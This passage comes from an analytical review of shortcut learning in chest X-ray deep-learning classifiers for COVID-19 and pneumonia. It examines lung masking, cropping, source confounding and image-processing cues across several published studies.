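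A network can fail on lungs-only images because they look unlike its training images, but this unfamiliarity does not easily explain good performance on images with the lungs removed. Unfamiliarity alone would make the ranking of patients more random and push the AUC towards 0.5. To rank sick patients above healthy ones, the network needs information that differs between them. The outline of the removed region could supply some of it, as in the retraining experiments.

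Pérez-García and colleagues gave the same edited images to two classifiers to check whether the edits had made the images unreadable. The classifier trained with source confounding failed on them, but the one trained on a single source did about as well as on real images. Unreadable images should have lowered the performance of both.

This control is good but incomplete, because two networks can respond differently to the same flaw. The edits were confined to boxes around the signs of disease, and Pérez-García and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that confining changes to a mask often leaves visible artefacts at its border. The confounded classifier might have classified images with such artefacts as positive because they were unfamiliar, much as Maguolo and Nanni's network did with children's X-rays. The single-source classifier's accuracy on the edited images also varied between training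 runs, with a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points. The researchers caution that a drop in performance on edited images does not necessarily predict performance in real use, since the edits may be poor.

Researchers can avoid the risk that an edit itself confuses the classifier by comparing real X-rays that differ in the suspected cue. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues did this with chest drains and found that their networks detected collapsed lungs better when the positive images showed drains. The gap was larger on X-rays from a hospital not used in training, where the AUC was 0.81 when all the positive images had drains and 0.66 when none did. But patients with drains may also have differed from the others in posture, projection or how ill they were, and comparing real images cannot hold those differences constant as a marker swap can.

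## Shortcuts inside the lungs and signs of disease outside them

A chest drain usually appears over the lung fields, but it treats a collapsed lung and is not a sign of one. An enlarged heart, which can be a sign of heart failure, lies outside the lung fields. Many of the experiments described so far assume that disease appears inside the lungs and shortcuts appear outside them. If that were always true, a network trained on the lungs alone could use only signs of disease, and one trained without them could use only shortcuts.

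### Networks trained on the lungs alone

Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, trained four standard networks twice, first on whole radiographs and then on radiographs with everything except the lungs blacked out. They used a two-class release of COVIDx, in which all the negative images came from the RSNA collection and the positive ones from five other repositories.

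They tested the networks on held-out COVIDx images and on X-rays from 11 medical centres in the Valencia region of Spain. Every Valencian patient had a positive or negative laboratory test on the day of the X-ray. The table shows the results for two of the networks. Precision means positive predictive value, and recall means sensitivity.

| Network trained on COVIDx | Visible area | COVIDx test images (precision / recall) | Valencian test images (precision / recall) |
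|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Whole image | 0.98 / 0.85 | 0.56 / 0.44 |
| VGG19 | Lungs only | 0.97 / 0.80 | 0.61 / 0.43 |
| ResNet50 | Whole image | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.61 / 0.48 |
| ResNet50 | Lungs only | 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.63 / 0.64 |

Each test set had 300 positive and 300 negative images, so accuracy can be calculated from precision and recall. With only the lungs visible, VGG19 was about 89% accurate on COVIDx and 58% on the Valencian images, while ResNet50 was about 92% and 63% accurate. Blacking out the background therefore did not lower the high COVIDx scores much or close the gap between the two datasets, although ResNet50 found more of the Valencian cases.

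Dhont and colleagues concluded that the networks still relied on a shortcut, based on overall differences in pixel values, such as contrast and noise, rather than on text or symbols.

The gap alone is weak evidence of a shortcut inside the lungs, because some of the infected Valencian patients probably had no visible disease. Networks trained on images of Valencian patients' lungs were only 65% to 68% accurate on Valencian test images.

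The same networks provide better evidence when tested on COVIDx. They were 65% to 72% accurate on its lung regions, while the networks trained on COVIDx were 89% to 92% accurate on the same images. If COVIDx were easier only because its patients had more obvious disease, the Valencian networks should have detected a larger share of the cases there than in their own dataset. But their recall was about the same on both, between 0.56 and 0.71. Differences in image processing may have lowered their performance on COVIDx, but the gap of about 20 percentage points in accuracy probably came largely from cues to the images' source.

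The experiment does not fully support the conclusion about text. It shows that a retrained network could do without text, but not that the networks trained on whole images had ignored it. Those networks' saliency maps often highlighted areas where text can appear.

Dhont and colleagues also trained whole-image networks on Valencian positives and COVIDx negatives, then tested them on Valencian negatives and COVIDx positives. The reported precision and recall imply that all four networks labelled roughly 95% or more of the Valencian negatives as COVID-19, after training in which every Valencian image was positive. An image's source could therefore almost completely determine the networks' answer, though the test does not show which parts of the image they used to identify the source. Cropping does not reliably prevent this reliance on source, since Ben Ahmed and colleagues' AUC of 0.38 came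 from images cropped to a box around the lungs.

### How equipment, file formats and age mark the lungs

The same detector and software produce every pixel of a radiograph, so a difference between two machines affects the lungs as well as the corners of the image. *Unveiling COVID-19 from CHEST X-Ray with Deep Learning* (2020) explains that contrast depends on the patient's body, the detector and scattered radiation, and that differently calibrated equipment can produce different ranges of brightness.

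JPEG compression also changes the texture throughout an image, because it divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards some of the fine detail in each. Dhont and colleagues used a mixture of JPEG files and files in PNG, a format that discards nothing.

A program can detect such traces even when a person can't see them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that random noise has a standard deviation of 4 grey levels on one machine and 5 on another. A single pixel would not be enough to tell the machines apart. But if a program estimates the standard deviation σ from n independent pixels, its estimate has a standard error of about σ/√(2n). For σ = 5 and 10,000 pixels of lung, the standard error is 0.035 grey levels. The difference of 1 grey level between the machines is about 28 times as large, so the program would hardly ever confuse them.

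Dhont and colleagues had tried to remove differences in brightness with histogram equalisation, which reassigns the grey levels so that each is about equally common. This can undo a simple change in brightness or contrast, because such a change keeps the grey levels in the same order, but it does not remove blur or noise. Noise, sharpness and texture are therefore more likely than overall brightness to explain the remaining shortcut.

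Equalisation can also carry information from the background into the lung pixels if researchers apply it before they black out the rest of the image. Suppose the lungs are the darkest part of a radiograph and fill 40% of it. Equalisation spreads their pixels over the darkest 40% of the scale, so their average brightness is 20% of the maximum. In an image that includes more of the arms and abdomen, the lungs might fill only 25%, and their average brightness would be 12.5%. A network given only the lungs could therefore detect how the radiographer framed the patient.

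Signs of age remain in an X-ray after lung masking because the ribs cross the lung fields. Harkness and colleagues list bone density among the signs of general health that were still visible when they cropped images to the chest.

Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues looked for differences in grey levels directly, without training a classifier. From each of PadChest, RSNA and CheXpert, they took 1,000 pneumonia images and 1,000 controls and counted how many pixels had each grey level. They did this for the whole image, the background and the lungs, and compared the resulting histograms using the Jensen-Shannon distance. For histograms P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, this is

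d(P, Q) = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

where the sums run over the grey levels. The distance is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms with no grey level in common.

In PadChest and RSNA, the backgrounds formed clusters that were mostly pneumonia images or mostly controls, while the lungs differed less. The usual assumption that shortcuts lie outside the lungs fits fairly well there.

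CheXpert showed no evident clusters, even in the background, but a network could still detect pneumonia in its images with the lungs removed. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues concluded that the bias in CheXpert and in the two mixtures they built from it was "ubiquitous in the image".

A histogram records how many pixels have each brightness but not where they are, so it can miss differences in sharpness, texture or posture. Cues of that kind could explain why CheXpert's histograms looked alike. For CheXpert on its own, "bias" may be the wrong word for some of what the network used, because all the images came from one hospital and patients with pneumonia may show signs of illness outside the lungs as well as inside them. The conclusion of bias is safer for the mixture with Cohen images, where image source is confounded with diagnosis.

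### Recognising the source from segmented lungs

A more direct test is whether a network can identify an image's source from the lungs alone. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* describes networks trained to sort images into the Cohen collection, RSNA and a small group from six other sources. The table gives F1 scores for VGG16, which did best on the isolated lungs. The last row is calculated from the make-up of the dataset and shows the scores of a hypothetical program that detects COVID-19 perfectly but has no other information about an image's source.

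| | Cohen collection | RSNA |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, whole image | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| VGG16, lungs only | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Perfect COVID-19 detector | 0.78 | 0.96 |

The imaginary program labels every COVID-19 image "Cohen" and every other image "RSNA". Of the 503 COVID-19 images, 418 came from the Cohen collection, so 83% of its "Cohen" labels would be correct, and it would find 73% of the 574 Cohen images. That gives an F1 score of 0.78 for Cohen. It would label 2,000 of the remaining 2,175 images correctly as RSNA, which gives an F1 score of 0.96 for RSNA.

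VGG16 beat the imaginary program on whole images, so it must have used information beyond the diagnosis, but it did not beat the program when given only the lungs. The researchers stress that RSNA was still easy to identify after segmentation, but a network could have reached 0.91 by recognising disease. They acknowledge that source and diagnosis overlap too much in their data to be measured separately.

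Conversely, part of the lungs-only network's score for diagnosing COVID-19 could have come from recognising which X-rays were from the Cohen collection.

They tried to determine whether the network identified COVID-19 or the source of the images by training it on COVID-19 images from the Cohen collection and testing it on COVID-19 images from two other sources, and then doing the reverse, always with the lungs alone. The AUC was 0.9, which they took as evidence that the network identified COVID-19.

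But RSNA supplied most of the negative images in both halves of the data. A network could recognise only RSNA images and give everything else the same high score. In the half with the Cohen images, it would rank every COVID-19 image above the 1,000 RSNA negatives and level with the other 156 negatives. Its AUC would be about 0.93 in that half and about 0.99 in the other. An AUC of 0.9 from the lungs alone therefore does not prove that a network used lung pathology. The researchers call this experiment less biased than their others, but not free of bias.

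### Signs of illness outside the lungs

Hardy-Werbin and colleagues trained their final classifier on images of the lungs alone. This removed oxygen tubes and intravenous lines from the images, but it also removed the heart, whose size is a real sign of one of the diseases the classifier was meant to distinguish.

They also hoped that blacking out the background had partly solved the problem of having collected each group's images in different years. This removes old markers and cables, but it leaves the effects of any change in the detector or software visible in the lungs.

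"Outside the lungs" covers at least three kinds of cue, and the boundaries between them are not always clear:

| What the cue reflects | Clear example | Hard example |
|---|---|---|
| The disease | Fluid around the lungs | A large heart shadow |
| Severity or treatment | A breathing tube | The printed words "AP Portable" |
| The source of the image | An arrow added by a journal | The image quality of a portable machine |

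A large heart shadow may be a sign of heart failure, but it may also appear because the X-ray beam passed through the chest from front to back. A network that responds to the large shadow could be detecting disease, the projection or both, and measuring the heart more precisely wouldn't show which.

The printed label "AP Portable" on a chest X-ray can indicate how ill the patient is, although it is not itself a sign of disease. It means that staff brought the machine to the patient, often because the patient could not stand. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* suggests that this label may have helped its whole-image networks recognise COVID-19, and that removing it may partly explain the lower scores on isolated lungs. A laterality marker is also printed text, but it doesn't indicate how ill the patient is.

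Portable and fixed machines also produce images of different quality, and in that dataset most of the portable images showed COVID-19 or another pneumonia. The machine determines this quality whether or not the patient is ill, but within one hospital it can indicate which patients were too ill to go to the radiology department. The difference is also visible inside the lungs, so masking out the rest of the image would not remove it.

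A breathing tube is weak evidence of which disease made the patient ill, since someone with severe bacterial pneumonia may need the same tube. It is therefore a shortcut for diagnosing COVID-19, even though it provides true information about the patient. A tube does make the diagnosis more likely on a ward where nearly every ventilated patient has COVID-19, but that may no longer be true on the same ward a year later.

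Hardy-Werbin and colleagues included X-rays taken up to seven days after diagnosis. Some of these may show equipment that doctors used because they already knew the diagnosis. A classifier that relied on such equipment would be of little help to a doctor who had not yet diagnosed the patient.

Some accuracy without the lungs is therefore expected, and it doesn't prove that every cue outside them is spurious. An AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia in CheXpert might partly reflect how ill the patients were. The accuracy of about 90% on COVIDx is much harder to explain by severity. In the UK data, projection alone gave an AUC of only 0.59, so severity would have to show in many other ways, and far more plainly, to account for the COVIDx result.

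### What changed when researchers removed the surroundings

Harkness and colleagues retrained their three best designs on images cropped to the smallest rectangle that contained both lungs. They used a rectangle rather than an exact outline to keep the heart and the middle of the chest in view.

Cropping made the networks slightly worse on the X-rays from Leeds. Xception, the best design, had an AUC of 0.77 with cropping and 0.78 without it. Harkness and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of shortcuts such as annotations. This is possible, but the crop also removed the arms, the neck and part of the abdomen, which may show how ill a patient is. And the difference of 0.01 is no larger than the variation between Xception's training runs.

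Cropping slightly improved two of the three designs on the images from Granada. It may have removed a shortcut that did not work in Spain. A simpler possible explanation is that the Spanish researchers had already cropped the Granada images, so networks trained on cropped images were tested on images more like their training data.

The networks still relied on projection after cropping. The cropped version of Xception mislabelled more AP images as COVID-19 than the original did. The heart remained inside the rectangle, so the networks could still use the size of its shadow as a cue.

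The cropped network also had a higher error rate on patients with other kinds of pneumonia, 51% instead of 40%. Harkness and colleagues conclude from this that cropping made it harder to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonias. Elsewhere, they suggest the opposite, because the cropped network's AUC fell further when they counted all pneumonias as positive. The error rate is the more direct measure. It suggests that something outside the rectangle had helped the original network reject other pneumonias, but it doesn't show whether that was an annotation or a sign of illness.

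General signs of illness outside the lungs should help a network on other collections too, unlike cues specific to one collection. When Dhont and colleagues tested networks trained on Valencian images, blacking out everything except the lungs lowered accuracy on Valencian test images by up to about five percentage points. On COVIDx, it raised accuracy for three of the four networks, with VGG19 improving from about 60% to 68%. DenseNet201's figures are identical with and without the background, which may be a copying error.

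The features the networks learned from outside the lungs therefore helped somewhat on the Valencian collection but hurt performance on the other one. This is more consistent with cues specific to the Valencian collection than with general signs of severity. The evidence is not conclusive, because the two collections may also differ in how ill their patients were and how often staff used portable machines.

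The Granada images can be used to test whether a classifier trained on whole images did learn something about diseased lungs. Radiologists had graded the severity of the disease visible in each positive image. All the images were PA and came from the same type of scanner, so the classifier could not infer the grade from the projection or scanner type. The table shows how often Xception, trained on whole images from the UK, labelled each group as COVID-19. The figure for uninfected patients is calculated from the model's reported precision and recall.

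| Granada patients | Labelled COVID-19 by Xception |
|---|---|
| Uninfected | about 5% |
| Infected, no visible disease | 1% |
| Infected, mild disease | about 6% |
| Infected, moderate disease | about 30% |
| Infected, severe disease | 67% |

Xception classified infected patients with clear lungs much like uninfected ones, and it made more positive calls as visible disease worsened. A network that recognised only the source of an image would not produce this pattern within one hospital. Lung opacities are the simplest explanation, though tubes and wires might contribute, since the sickest patients are more likely to have them. The table is fairly good evidence that this network used lung pathology.
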